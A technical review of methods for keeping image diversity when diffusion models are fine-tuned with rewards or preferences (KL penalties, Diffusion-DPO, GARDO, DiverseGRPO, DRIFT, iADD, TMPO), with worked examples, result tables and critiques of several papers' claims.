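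Cycles do not reliably prevent collapse in image generation. The equilibrium includes only images in a cycle at the top, so it can still exclude many acceptable kinds. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their judge produces cycles. Training may also fail to settle on the mixture even when one exists. Gao and colleagues show that the pull from win rates is partly rotational, so it is not the gradient of any objective. The policy can keep moving from one favourite to the next, as in rock, paper, scissors.

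*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a KL penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium, even where there was a tie or several possible mixtures without it. At that equilibrium, the policy is the tilted distribution in which each image's reward is its win rate against the policy. In the example of night and daylight signs, the win rates differ by 0.1. If the reference model draws both equally often, the equilibrium odds are the same as for a scalar reward lead of 0.1, which gives 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1. The penalty can therefore preserve daylight signs in this example, which the win rates alone would not do.

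### Diffusion-DPO: fitting choices without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO also learns from pairs of images, but its ideal optimum is different from Pref-GRPO's. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on recorded choices between a preferred image x_w and a rejected image x_l. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes DPO as a way to reach the same goal as training on a learned reward, without fitting the reward model or running reinforcement learning. For one pair, the loss is

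−log S( β [ log( π(x_w)/π_ref(x_w) ) − log( π(x_l)/π_ref(x_l) ) ] ),

where S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to draw the preferred image, relative to the reference model, and less likely to draw the rejected one.

The probability of a finished image is intractable for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO works with the denoising path. It adds noise to both images and measures how accurately the policy and the reference model remove it. The policy lowers the loss by improving on the reference model more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, the related method D3PO differs mainly in taking its noisy images from the model's own denoising process.

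Suppose people's choices follow the formula behind HPS v2, in which the chance of choosing an image depends on its lead in an underlying score r. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, the DPO loss is lowest when, for every pair,

β [ log( π(x)/π_ref(x) ) − log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ] = r(x) − r(y).

Deng and colleagues' PRDP trains a model to satisfy the same equation, using rewards from a scorer. The equation's solution is again the tilted distribution. DPO therefore has the same ideal optimum as a KL-penalised scalar reward, although it never assigns rewards to images during training.

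A 60 per cent preference for night signs over daylight ones corresponds to a score lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model draws both equally often, DPO's ideal policy at β = 1 draws 60 per cent night signs, the same share that people chose. At β = 0.1, it draws about 58 night signs for every daylight one. Unpenalised win-rate training has no β and would end with only night signs.

Actual preference data can push DPO further than this. If every recorded choice favoured night signs, the fitted score lead would be infinite, and the ideal policy would drop daylight signs at any β. Something similar can happen when each pair has only one recorded choice, because a flexible enough model can fit that choice as if it were certain and keep lowering the loss by making the rejected image less and less likely. Stopping training early limits this, but the trained policy is then no longer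 the ideal one.

*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measured diversity throughout DPO training, using LPIPS distances between images for the same prompt and the variance of DINO features. Standard DPO produced less diverse images than the paper's own method on both measures, and the gap grew as training continued. The paper attributes this to a gradual contraction towards narrow, high-reward modes, but the comparison does not separate the effect of a concentrated target from that of imperfect training. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists Diffusion-DPO and D3PO among methods that often collapse, but it does so in a review of earlier work and presents no measurements for either method there.

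## Diversity bonuses

A diversity bonus rewards an image for differing from the others made for the same prompt. A win rate also depends on the other images in a group, but it does not reward difference. To apply the bonus, the program measures how far each image is from the others and gives the unusual ones a larger reward or a larger update. Clark and colleagues' LPIPS term for DRaFT was an early attempt, although it mostly compared images made for different prompts.

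Li and colleagues argue in *TMPO* that methods with diversity bonuses still optimise a scalar reward and can therefore still collapse. This is too strong as a general claim, because some bonuses change the optimum. Whether a bonus does so depends on its formula and weight.

### When a bonus prevents collapse

An unpenalised policy ends up drawing only its best image because the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. The expected distance between two independent samples is not linear:

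D(p) = Σ p(x) p(y) d(x, y).

Each term is the product of two probabilities. A policy that always generates the same image has D = 0, and can raise D by occasionally generating a different one.

Suppose night signs score 1.0 and daylight signs 0.9. Signs of the same kind are identical, and the two kinds lie a distance of 1 apart. If the policy draws night signs with probability p and the bonus has weight λ, the objective is

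0.9 + 0.1p + 2λp(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5 + 0.025/λ. At λ = 0.1, the best policy draws 75 per cent night signs. At λ = 0.05 or less, it draws nothing else. So a bonus can prevent collapse without any reference model, but only if it is heavy enough for the gap in reward. The first few daylight signs gain 2λ per unit of probability and cost 0.1, so a small λ does not pay for them. A KL penalty has no such cut-off, since its optimum always leaves the daylight signs some probability.

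GRPO weakens the bonus further. It rewards each image for its own distance from the others, but not for the distance it adds to theirs. In a large group, this halves the pressure toward diversity and moves the balance to p = 0.5 + 0.05/λ, so collapse is already complete at λ = 0.1. Gao and colleagues make the same criticism of using GRPO for rewards meant to benefit a whole group.

### How GARDO works

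He et al. designed GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization) to learn as fast as unpenalised training without reward hacking. Only the last of its three parts directly concerns diversity.

The first part applies the KL penalty, at β = 0.04, only to the tenth of the images with the highest uncertainty, U. An image's U is the share of the batch it outscores on the training reward, minus the average of the shares it outscores on the aesthetics predictor and ImageReward. For example, if the training reward is text accuracy, a sign that outscores 95 per cent of the batch on that reward, but only 20 per cent on aesthetics and 30 per cent on ImageReward, has U = 0.70 and is probably legible but ugly.

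The fraction of images penalised grows from a tenth when the batch's average U rises above its range over the last 20 epochs, and shrinks when the average falls below that range. This rule seems poorly suited to its purpose, because only ties can change the average U. In a batch without ties, the shares average about one half under every scorer, so the average U is zero however badly the scorers disagree. As more images earn the full score for text or objects, ties on the training reward lower the average, and the rule then penalises fewer images. In practice the penalised fraction stayed near 10 per cent.

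The second part of GARDO resets the reference model to the current policy when the KL loss exceeds 0.0001 or after 100 gradient steps, whichever comes first. Unlike CRD, GARDO has no second penalty tied to the original model, so nothing limits the policy's total drift from that model.

He et al. justify the resets partly on the grounds that the fixed penalty keeps a rare image rare even when it earns the same reward as a common one. Resetting does not fix this, because each new target preserves the odds between the two images.

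The third part is the diversity bonus. For image i with DINOv3 features e_i, the program finds the cosine distance to the nearest other image in the group,

d_i = the minimum, over all j ≠ i, of 1 − cos(e_i, e_j),

and replaces the advantage A_i with A_i · d_i if A_i is positive. Negative advantages stay as they are. Multiplying avoids having to balance a bonus against a reward on a different scale, and an image that scores below average gains nothing by being strange.

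### Whether the bonus amplifies anything

He and colleagues describe this step as amplifying the advantages of good and unusual images, but the formula as printed almost always shrinks those advantages. Cosine distance exceeds 1 only when two feature vectors point in broadly opposite directions, and the average distance they measured is about 0.22, assuming the published figures are multiplied by 100, as they appear to be. The distance to the nearest neighbour is no larger than the average distance to the group, and usually smaller. He and colleagues mention no rescaling in the paper, though their code may contain some.

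If d = 0.2 for every image, advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 become −1.34, −0.45, +0.09 and +0.27. Training then mostly pushes the policy away from poor images and only weakly towards good ones. That alone might slow the loss of diversity, because the policy concentrates less on the particular high-scoring images it has sampled. A run that multiplied every positive advantage by a constant 0.2 would show how much of GARDO's benefit does not depend on distance, but He et al. do not report one.

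Restricting the bonus to positive advantages also limits which kinds of image it can preserve. In the example above, daylight signs always score below the average of a mixed group, so they never receive the bonus, and the policy still ends up drawing only night signs. Because GARDO can favour rare images only among those that already score well, it is more useful with a text or object check, where many kinds of image tie for the top score, than with a preference score that ranks one kind slightly below another.

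In their toy experiment, He and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussian clusters, several of which carried a high reward. Under the reference model, the central rewarded cluster had a tenth of the probability density of the others. The diversity part of the method alone recovered all the rewarded clusters, including the central one, and the full method also reached the maximum reward. This setup suits the method because the rare mode has a high reward. The experiment does not test whether the bonus can recover a mode whose reward is lower but acceptable.

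### GARDO's results on images

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the diversity part:

| Run | Score on trained task | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| Text, 600 steps, no diversity part | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 19.89 |
| Text, 600 steps, full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
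| Text, 1,400 steps, full GARDO | 0.96 | 9.51 | 22.31 | 21.03 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps, no diversity part | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps, full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

On GenEval, the full method matched the score of unpenalised training and finished with more diversity than the pretrained model. Unpenalised runs of the same length ended with a diversity score near 16. The diversity bonus accounts for the rise in diversity from 19.98 to 24.95. It also raised HPSv3, so the added diversity is probably not just image grain.

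Some reward hacking remained. After GenEval training, HPSv3 and PickScore were below their starting values. In the text run, both scores fell between steps 600 and 1,400, and so did diversity, which is consistent with the resets letting the policy drift. The paper's other two held-out quality scores, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, look better after GenEval training, but they are not fully held out because the program uses them to decide which images to penalise.

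In the counting test, a model trained with GARDO on one to nine objects drew ten objects correctly 38 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the unpenalised model.

With DiffusionNFT, GARDO again reached 0.95 on GenEval, and HPSv3 rose to 12.17, but diversity fell by a third, from 21.84 in the pretrained model to 14.57. This was still the highest diversity among the trained models; an ordinary KL penalty with the same β gave 13.87. The diversity gain seen with GRPO therefore does not carry over to every algorithm.

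### DiverseGRPO: a bonus for small clusters

A bonus can also depend on how many images in the group are of the same kind. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, start from an equation for the share w_k of images that belong to mode k:

dw_k/dt = w_k ( r_k − average reward ),

where r_k is the mode's average reward. Modes above the average grow and the rest shrink, until only the best remains. This is the natural-gradient law from the discussion of tied images, so exact ties would survive it.

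To counter this, the program measures the distance between every pair of images with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. It then applies spectral clustering. This turns the distances into a graph with strong links between similar images, computes coordinates from the graph's eigenvectors, and divides the images into a set number of clusters. An image in a cluster of n_k out of N images has the reward

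R = Q + β √(N/n_k),

where Q is the ordinary score and β, here the weight of the bonus, is 0.7. In a group of 24, a lone image gets a bonus of 3.43, and an image in a cluster of 12 gets 0.99.

This formula does better in the two-sign example than one based on average distance. The table gives the share of night signs at which each bonus balances the reward, assuming large groups and a program that sorts the signs perfectly:

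| Weight of bonus | Expected distance, exact optimum | Each image's own mean distance | Cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 100% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 75% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 57% | 55% |

In this calculation, daylight signs never disappear, because the cluster bonus grows without limit as they become rare. But real groups are finite, and a kind of image that doesn't appear in the group gets no bonus.

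DiverseGRPO also restrains the early denoising steps. When Liu and colleagues let images share the first part of their denoising path, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66 per cent of the loss of diversity. An ordinary KL penalty is weakest in these early steps because it divides by the variance of the noise. With Flow-GRPO's schedule, the penalty's weight on a squared difference in velocity is proportional to (1 − t)/t, which is 81 times larger at t = 0.1, near the finished image, than at t = 0.9. DiverseGRPO drops the division and penalises only the first four steps.

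Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and reached an average DreamSim distance of 0.152, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO, at a slightly higher PickScore. The distance rose by about 14 per cent in a test with FLUX.1-dev, and by about the same in one with HPSv3 as the reward. BeyondFID, their measure of how much of the pretrained model's range remains, nearly tripled in the Stable Diffusion test with PickScore.

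DiverseGRPO was compared with a baseline that had no KL penalty, which was omitted because it slowed learning. The comparison therefore cannot show whether DiverseGRPO beats a well-chosen penalty. The diversity measures also overlap with the training signals. DreamSim defines the clusters used in training, and BeyondFID compares images with those of the pretrained model, which the early-step penalty keeps the trained model close to. The main results table gives no diversity score for the pretrained model, so it doesn't show how much diversity either method lost. Diversity still fell during training with DiverseGRPO, but more slowly than with the baseline.

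### DRIFT: a bonus that is meant to leave the optimum alone

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give each image a bonus equal to its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. The method, DRIFT, presents this as potential-based reward shaping, a standard technique that adds rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. At each denoising step, the added reward is

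γ d(next image) − d(current image),

where d is the diversity and γ a discount factor. Over the whole path, the intermediate terms cancel. With the diversity of the starting noise set to zero, what remains is γ^T d(x_0), the discounted diversity of the finished image.

The paper's theorem that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original does not hold. The standard result requires the potential to take a fixed value, normally zero, when the process ends, and d(x_0) is not fixed. The bonus that remains after the cancellation is an ordinary diversity bonus, which Liu and colleagues warn can move the optimum. The proof also assumes that the bonus is a function of one image's state, but it depends on the other images in the group. If the theorem did hold, the bonus could not prevent collapse when the original optimum is a single image, because it would leave that optimum unchanged.

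In the final method, the program normalises the reward and the bonus separately within each group, then adds the two advantages, with weight λ on the bonus. This avoids problems of scale, but the balance between reward and diversity shifts abruptly as λ changes. In the two-sign example, the normalised bonus is the negative of the normalised reward whenever night signs are in the majority, so night signs take over if λ is below 1, while the two kinds stay close to even if it is above 1. Real images vary within each kind, which should make this change more gradual.

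DRIFT also adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training, more at early steps than at late ones, so that one prompt covers a wider range of images. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half whose rewards are closest together. Discarding unusual images can help preserve variety. When most signs are night signs, the chosen half will often contain only night signs, and the update then can neither make daylight signs rarer nor reward them. Training on this half gave better combinations of reward and diversity than training on images with widely spread rewards.

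Liu and colleagues reran GARDO and DiverseGRPO for comparison, and Li and colleagues later used GARDO as a baseline for TMPO. These are DRIFT's results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, with the reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Recall of pretrained range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.17 | 0.647 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 | 0.07 |
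| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.401 | 0.08 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.444 | 0.14 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.440 | 0.13 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 0.17 |

All three diversity methods beat GRPO on both measures, and DRIFT did best. Yet DRIFT still lost 27 per cent of the pretrained model's DreamSim diversity and most of its recall. Recall exaggerates the loss if training shifts all the images to a new style, because they no longer cover the pretrained model's range. DreamSim diversity does not have this problem. GARDO lost 31 per cent here, but almost nothing in its own GRPO experiments. The most likely reason is that a preference score rates whole kinds of image below average, and GARDO's bonus does not apply to below-average images. But rival researchers ran this comparison and may not have used the best settings for GARDO.

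### iADD: no bonus at all

In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) try to preserve variety without adding it to the reward. Their method trains 5 of the 20 denoising steps at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20. At intervals, it also compares several partly denoised images for a prompt, drops those that seem likely to earn a low reward and branches from the promising ones. This selection is called Feynman–Kac guidance, after the theory of reweighting random paths.

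Neupane and colleagues' advice on early steps contradicts both HRF and DiverseGRPO, although all three papers hold that these steps influence variety the most. In HRF, Barceló and colleagues leave the early steps untrained, and DiverseGRPO restrains them. Neupane and colleagues train a few of them first, arguing that a few influential updates can raise the reward with less disturbance overall. As evidence, they measured how strongly the model squeezes the space of starting noise when it turns noise into images, and found that updating only a few steps led to less squeezing than updating all of them. The measure is indirect, since a model could lose a whole kind of image while spreading the others more widely.

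In experiments with iADD, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on CLIPScore. On prompts about animals doing human things, with 24 images per prompt, the average LPIPS distance was 0.769 for iADD and 0.762 for DanceGRPO, which had a slightly higher CLIPScore. Combining iADD with GRPO raised the LPIPS distance to 0.778 and the CLIPScore to 0.413, compared with DanceGRPO's CLIPScore of 0.389. These differences in variety within a prompt are small. The Inception Score, the main measure of diversity in the experiments, shows a clearer advantage for iADD, but it relies on a classifier's labels and also depends on how recognisable the objects are. Over all the image prompts, the Inception Score fell from 1.351 before training to 1.324 with iADD.

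Li and colleagues' objection applies fully to iADD. It still maximizes an expected reward, so its optimum is still the highest-scoring image. Neupane and colleagues also report each method at the checkpoint with the best balance between reward and Inception Score, which amounts to early stopping. Their results show that iADD reaches a better balance during training, but not that training would end at a better one. Branching adds some pressure to concentrate, because copies of a promising path share their early steps and so produce similar images. It nonetheless raised the Inception Score in Neupane and colleagues' ablation.

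### How a policy can exploit the measure

A diversity bonus is also a proxy that a policy can hack, most simply by adding noise to its images. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that noisy, low-quality images can earn exaggerated diversity scores, so they cap the bonus. The cap limits how much these images can gain, but they can still earn the maximum. When the cap was set too low, most images reached it early, the bonus no longer distinguished between them, and diversity fell quickly.

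GARDO's rule for below-average images prevents this only when the damage lowers the reward. A legible sign covered in grain still passes the text check, so it has a positive advantage if some other images fail. If the grain also sets it apart in DINOv3 features, it gets a larger update than a clean sign. Discouraging the grain then depends on the selective KL penalty.

A bonus for the average distance between samples can also favour a policy that drops a mode. Suppose there are three kinds of sign that differ only in brightness: dark (0), medium (0.5) and bright (1). A policy that draws all three equally often has an expected distance of 0.44 between samples, while one that draws only dark and bright signs, half each, has 0.50. With squared distances, as in DRIFT, the gap widens to 0.33 against 0.50. A strong bonus of this kind would make the policy stop drawing medium signs even if all three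 kinds earned the same reward. GARDO's nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem because near-copies earn almost nothing, however far they are from the other extreme.

Clustering has a different weakness because it divides each group into a set number of clusters even if the images are nearly identical. In a collapsed group, it would have to separate the signs by trivial differences, such as a small shift in position, and the smallest cluster would get the largest bonus.

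Other exploits work even when the network that measures distance is accurate. If the prompt asks for a black-and-white sign, an image in colour differs from the rest of its group and earns a bonus, even though it ignores the request. To discourage this, the main reward has to penalise the error by more than the bonus, but preference scores are often insensitive to such details.

The diversity bonuses in GARDO, DiverseGRPO and DRIFT all compare images made for the same prompt, so a policy could receive the full bonus and still produce similar images for different prompts.

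## Matching a reward distribution instead of maximising reward

Li and colleagues argue that KL penalties, pairwise rewards and diversity bonuses don't remove the cause of mode collapse, because each still maximises a scalar reward. Their alternative, trajectory matching policy optimisation (TMPO), trains the policy to match a reward distribution. An image that scores slightly below the best one should then appear slightly less often instead of disappearing.

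The idea comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which other researchers had already applied to diffusion models.

### GFlowNets and diffusion

A GFlowNet builds an object in steps and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. If one object earns twice the reward of another, a perfectly trained GFlowNet produces it twice as often.

Training adjusts a forward policy P_F(s′ | s), the probability of moving from an unfinished object s to the next stage s′. A backward policy P_B(s | s′) gives the probability that s′ came from s. Each stage also has a flow F(s), which for a finished object equals the reward. The probabilities are correct when every step satisfies a condition called detailed balance:

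P_F(s′ | s) F(s) = P_B(s | s′) F(s′).

The survey *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (2025) fits denoising into this scheme by treating the denoising step as the forward policy and the step that adds noise during pretraining as the backward policy. The flow of a noisy image summarises the rewards of the clean images it could have come from.

*Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion to match a reward distribution. Its method, DAG, needs only the reward's value. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ∇-GFlowNet, which differentiates the balance condition so that training can also use the reward's gradient.

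The two methods' target distributions also differ, with DAG's proportional to R(x)^β and ∇-GFlowNet's to π_ref(x) R(x)^β. Liu, Xiao and colleagues treat a preference score r as the logarithm of R, so the second target is proportional to π_ref(x) exp(βr(x)). This is the tilted distribution, with β now the inverse of a temperature. Training with a KL penalty already has this target, so ∇-GFlowNet changes only how training approaches it.

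They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetics predictor for 200 updates, using the same 45 animal prompts as in the DDPO experiments. They measured diversity as the variance of DreamSim features:

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.83 | 35.9 |
| DDPO | 6.68 | 33.0 |
| DRaFT, gradient through the last step | 10.16 | 4.2 |
| DAG | 7.73 | 15.9 |
| DAG's loss, with the pretrained model in the target | 7.20 | 19.4 |
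| ∇-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 29.7 |

DAG lost more than half the diversity even though it matches a distribution. Adding the pretrained model to its target helped only a little, so most of ∇-GFlowNet's advantage over DAG probably comes from the gradient or other details of training. Liu, Xiao and colleagues also compared checkpoints throughout training and found that ∇-GFlowNet gave better combinations of reward and diversity, so its advantage over DRaFT does not come only from DRaFT having trained further towards a high score.

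In tests on the aesthetic score, β ranged from 5,000 to 10,000, and higher values reduced diversity. Consider two images that the pretrained model generates equally often, one scoring 0.01 higher than the other. If the code does not rescale β, the target at β = 5,000 makes the higher-scoring image about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely. A model that matched this target would generate almost nothing but the top-scoring image. In that case, the trained model's images stayed varied because training was short and an extra term limited how much each update could change the model.

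### One round of TMPO

Li and colleagues object that detailed balance requires an estimate of the flow at every step, and that errors in these estimates accumulate. TMPO avoids this by comparing whole denoising paths:

1. The sampler makes 27 images for a prompt in six denoising steps. Three of the steps are random, and at each of these every path splits into three. The paths share the computation before each split. Early splits vary the composition and late ones the detail, and the later splits move towards the end of denoising as training progresses.

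2. The program converts the rewards R_i into target shares,

   q_i = exp(βR_i) / Σ_j exp(βR_j).

3. It converts the probabilities of the paths under the policy, P(τ_i), into policy shares,

   p_i = P(τ_i) / Σ_j P(τ_j).

4. Each path receives the advantage A_i = log q_i − log p_i, which is positive when the policy's share is below the target share.

5. The program makes the usual clipped update, recentring the probability ratios as in *GRPO-Guard*.

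Dividing by the group's total removes the normalising constant over all possible images, which would be intractable to compute. As in ∇-GFlowNet, β is an inverse temperature. It rises from 0.8 to 2.0 early in training, so the temperature falls from 1.25 to 0.5.

In principle, this gives training a stopping point that GRPO lacks. When the two sets of shares match, every advantage is zero even if the rewards differ. GRPO continues to favour the higher-scoring images in any group whose rewards differ.

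### Results on FLUX.1-dev

Li and colleagues trained separate models on GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore. They ran all the baselines themselves, with 27 images per prompt. Flow-GRPO, MixGRPO and TreeGRPO had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.03, and GARDO had its selective penalty at 0.04. The diversity figures are mean cosine distances between DINOv2 features:

| Model | GenEval | Diversity | Text accuracy | Diversity | PickScore | Diversity |
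|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.647 | 0.211 | 0.591 | 0.215 | 22.30–22.60* | 0.214 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.943 | 0.201 | 0.940 | 0.208 | 24.21 | 0.209 |
| MixGRPO | 0.932 | 0.183 | 0.919 | 0.179 | 23.93 | 0.183 |
| TreeGRPO | 0.939 | 0.181 | 0.921 | 0.180 | 23.66 | 0.176 |
| GARDO | 0.923 | 0.238 | 0.931 | 0.228 | 23.96 | 0.212 |
| TMPO | 0.949 | 0.247 | 0.935 | 0.241 | 24.28 | 0.252 |

\* The same pretrained model scored 22.60 in the PickScore comparison and 22.30 in the GenEval one, so 22.60 is the baseline for the PickScore runs.

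TMPO had the highest diversity on all three tasks and the best score on two. It was also the fastest, at 68 seconds per iteration on PickScore compared with 109 for Flow-GRPO.

The table does not support the claim that the older remedies lead to collapse. With its KL penalty, Flow-GRPO lost only 2 to 5 per cent of the pretrained model's diversity. That drop of 0.005 to 0.010 is no larger than the variation in the figure for FLUX.1-dev itself, which ranges from 0.211 to 0.221 between the paper's tables. GARDO, which has a diversity bonus, exceeded the pretrained model's diversity on GenEval and text and almost matched it on PickScore. MixGRPO and TreeGRPO lost more, 13 to 18 per cent, but were still far from producing one image per prompt.

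Li and colleagues report that TMPO improves diversity by an average of 9.1 per cent over existing methods. This figure matches TMPO's average lead over the next most diverse model in each test. In the PickScore test, that model is the untrained FLUX.1-dev.

A test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore gave a similar ranking. Diversity was 0.213 before training, 0.195 after Flow-GRPO, 0.227 after GARDO and 0.239 after TMPO. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, GARDO reduced diversity by 31 per cent with the same model and reward, whereas here it increased diversity by 7 per cent. The two papers use different measures and settings, but a disagreement this large shows how much a baseline's results can depend on who runs it. The baselines here had a higher learning rate than TMPO on the GenEval and text tasks, which may have moved them further from the pretrained model.

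### What a perfect match would contain

A policy that matched TMPO's target exactly would still depend on a scalar reward. The target makes one image exp(β(R_1 − R_2)) times as likely as another, which is the ratio under a KL penalty with the reference model's probabilities left out. At β = 2, an image that passes a pass-or-fail check is 7.4 times as likely as one that fails. At β = 25, which corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.04, it is 70 billion times as likely. Much of the variety in TMPO's target therefore comes from its small β.

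Because the target leaves out the reference model, a rare kind of image doesn't stay rare if it scores as well as a common one, so the target can be more varied than the pretrained model. But nothing in the target favours natural-looking images. As with MARA, a model that exactly matched the target for a text-reading reward would produce mostly grainy pictures with legible words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the target can be only as good as the reward model.

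### The direction of the KL divergence

Li and colleagues say that TMPO inherits the mode-covering behaviour of the forward KL. Their proof starts from the identity

Σ q_i A_i = KL(q, p),

which is correct. But the loss does not weight the images by their target shares. It draws them from the policy and gives each the same weight. Averaging the same advantages with the policy's shares gives Σ p_i A_i = −KL(p, q), the negative of the reverse KL.

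The gradient shows the same thing. The following derivation is an independent check and does not come from *TMPO*. Let π(τ) be the probability of a denoising path under the policy, and G(τ) = exp(βR(τ))/Z its probability under the target. In a large group, the advantage is log G(τ) − log π(τ) plus a constant. The constant has no effect on the average update, because the average of ∇log π(τ) over the policy's own samples is zero. What remains is

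E_π[ (log G(τ) − log π(τ)) ∇log π(τ) ] = −∇KL(π, G) = ∇( β E_π[R(τ)] + H(π) ),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy. TMPO therefore follows the gradient of the reverse KL, which is the same as maximising the reward plus an entropy bonus. In a small group, the constant depends slightly on the sampled paths, which adds some bias but does not turn the update into forward-KL training. To follow the forward KL, the program would have to weight each sampled path by the ratio G(τ)/π(τ) instead of its logarithm.

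The paper's appendix makes a weaker claim than its main text. It shows only that each path's weight has the same sign as in the gradient of the forward KL within the group, and it describes TMPO as sampling in a "reverse KL" regime. Matching signs do not establish that TMPO minimises the forward KL, because the sizes of the weights determine which objective the average update follows.

The difference matters most when a mode has almost disappeared. Suppose again that half of the target is night scenes. The table compares the two directions as the policy stops drawing them. The pull is the rate at which each objective improves as the log-odds of a night scene increase:

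| Policy's share of night scenes | Night scene's advantage over a day scene | Chance that 27 independent samples include one | Pull under reverse KL | Pull under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | almost 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 24% | 0.046 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.003% | 0.000014 | 0.50 |

Li and colleagues correctly say that the advantage of a vanishing mode grows without limit, but the policy's probability of drawing that mode falls much faster than the advantage rises. If a group contains no night scenes, for example, it provides no signal to bring them back.

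Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, reach the same conclusion about related methods for language models. They say that FlowRL, which is inspired by GFlowNets, still minimises the reverse KL because sampling from the target is intractable. Their method adds a penalty to GRPO for the squared difference between target and policy shares. It differentiates through the policy shares, which TMPO treats as constants. It also can compare only the answers that appear in the group.

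### Why the entropy bonus has almost no effect

An entropy bonus could still preserve variety, as a KL penalty does. But TMPO's formulas have a further problem that the paper does not discuss. At each random step, the sampler computes a mean μ and draws the next noisy image as μ + γε, where ε is fresh noise and the schedule fixes γ. The log-probability of that draw is −‖ε‖²/2 plus a constant. For a path that the policy has just drawn, log P(τ) therefore depends only on how large the random noise was, not on whether the path led to a common or a rare kind of image.

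The entropy of the paths is also fixed, because every step has the same spread whatever the model's weights. The entropy bonus therefore has no gradient, and the average update becomes β∇E[R], which is ordinary reward maximisation. The policy can still collapse even though the entropy of its paths stays constant, because later denoising steps can turn many different noisy images into nearly the same final image. Language models do not have this problem, because training can change the spread of their word choices.

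TMPO also divides each log-probability by the number of latent dimensions before computing the shares. A 512 × 512 image in FLUX's latent space has 65,536 dimensions, so the random differences between paths shrink to about 0.005. Every policy share is then very close to 1/27, and the advantage is approximately

A_i = βR_i − log( the mean of exp(βR_j) over the group ).

Dividing log-probabilities by a constant before the softmax makes the shares more equal, so the division does not cancel out, contrary to what Li and colleagues say. Without the division, the random differences would be about 300 and would overwhelm the reward.

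With β = 2, the approximation gives four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 advantages of −0.70, −0.30, +0.10 and +0.50. If the four rewards are instead evenly spaced from 0.700 to 0.703, the advantages are only about ±0.003 and ±0.001. So TMPO's advantages behave much like GRPO's would without the division by the group's standard deviation.

DAG and ∇-GFlowNet avoid this problem because they compare the policy's probability with another probability that varies from path to path. DAG uses the probability of the noising steps, and ∇-GFlowNet effectively uses the pretrained model's probability. TMPO instead sets the backward probability to 1, because each point in its sampling tree has only one parent. Each point does have only one parent among the 27 sampled paths, but many noisy images outside the tree could lead to the same picture.

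Li and colleagues write in the main text that TMPO needs no auxiliary regularisation, but the training procedure in the appendix includes a KL penalty towards the reference model. They do not report the penalty's coefficient. With this penalty, the formulas describe something close to KL-penalised reward maximisation, one of the approaches that TMPO is meant to replace. The released code may differ from the formulas.

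### Where TMPO's diversity might come from

The measured diversity still needs an explanation, since TMPO's images were 12 to 18 per cent more varied than the pretrained model's. Li and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn while training on PickScore:

| Variant | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full TMPO | 24.28 | 0.252 |
| β fixed at 1 | 23.89 | 0.250 |
| 27 independent paths instead of a tree | 24.11 | 0.245 |
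| Fixed branch points | 23.88 | 0.239 |
| Balance at each step instead of over whole paths | 23.11 | 0.223 |

Fixing β at 1 makes TMPO's target flatter, so diversity should have increased if TMPO were matching that target. Instead, diversity stayed about the same and the reward rose less. This is the expected result if β mainly sets the size of the reward signal, but one comparison is not enough to confirm this.

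The tree is not the main source of diversity either, since independent paths gave almost the same result. No control run combines GRPO's advantage with TMPO's sampler, clipping and KL penalty, so the gain could come from any of those three components or from smaller updates. Dropping the division by the standard deviation probably contributes little, because it prevented only a small part of the diversity loss in He and colleagues' GenEval runs.

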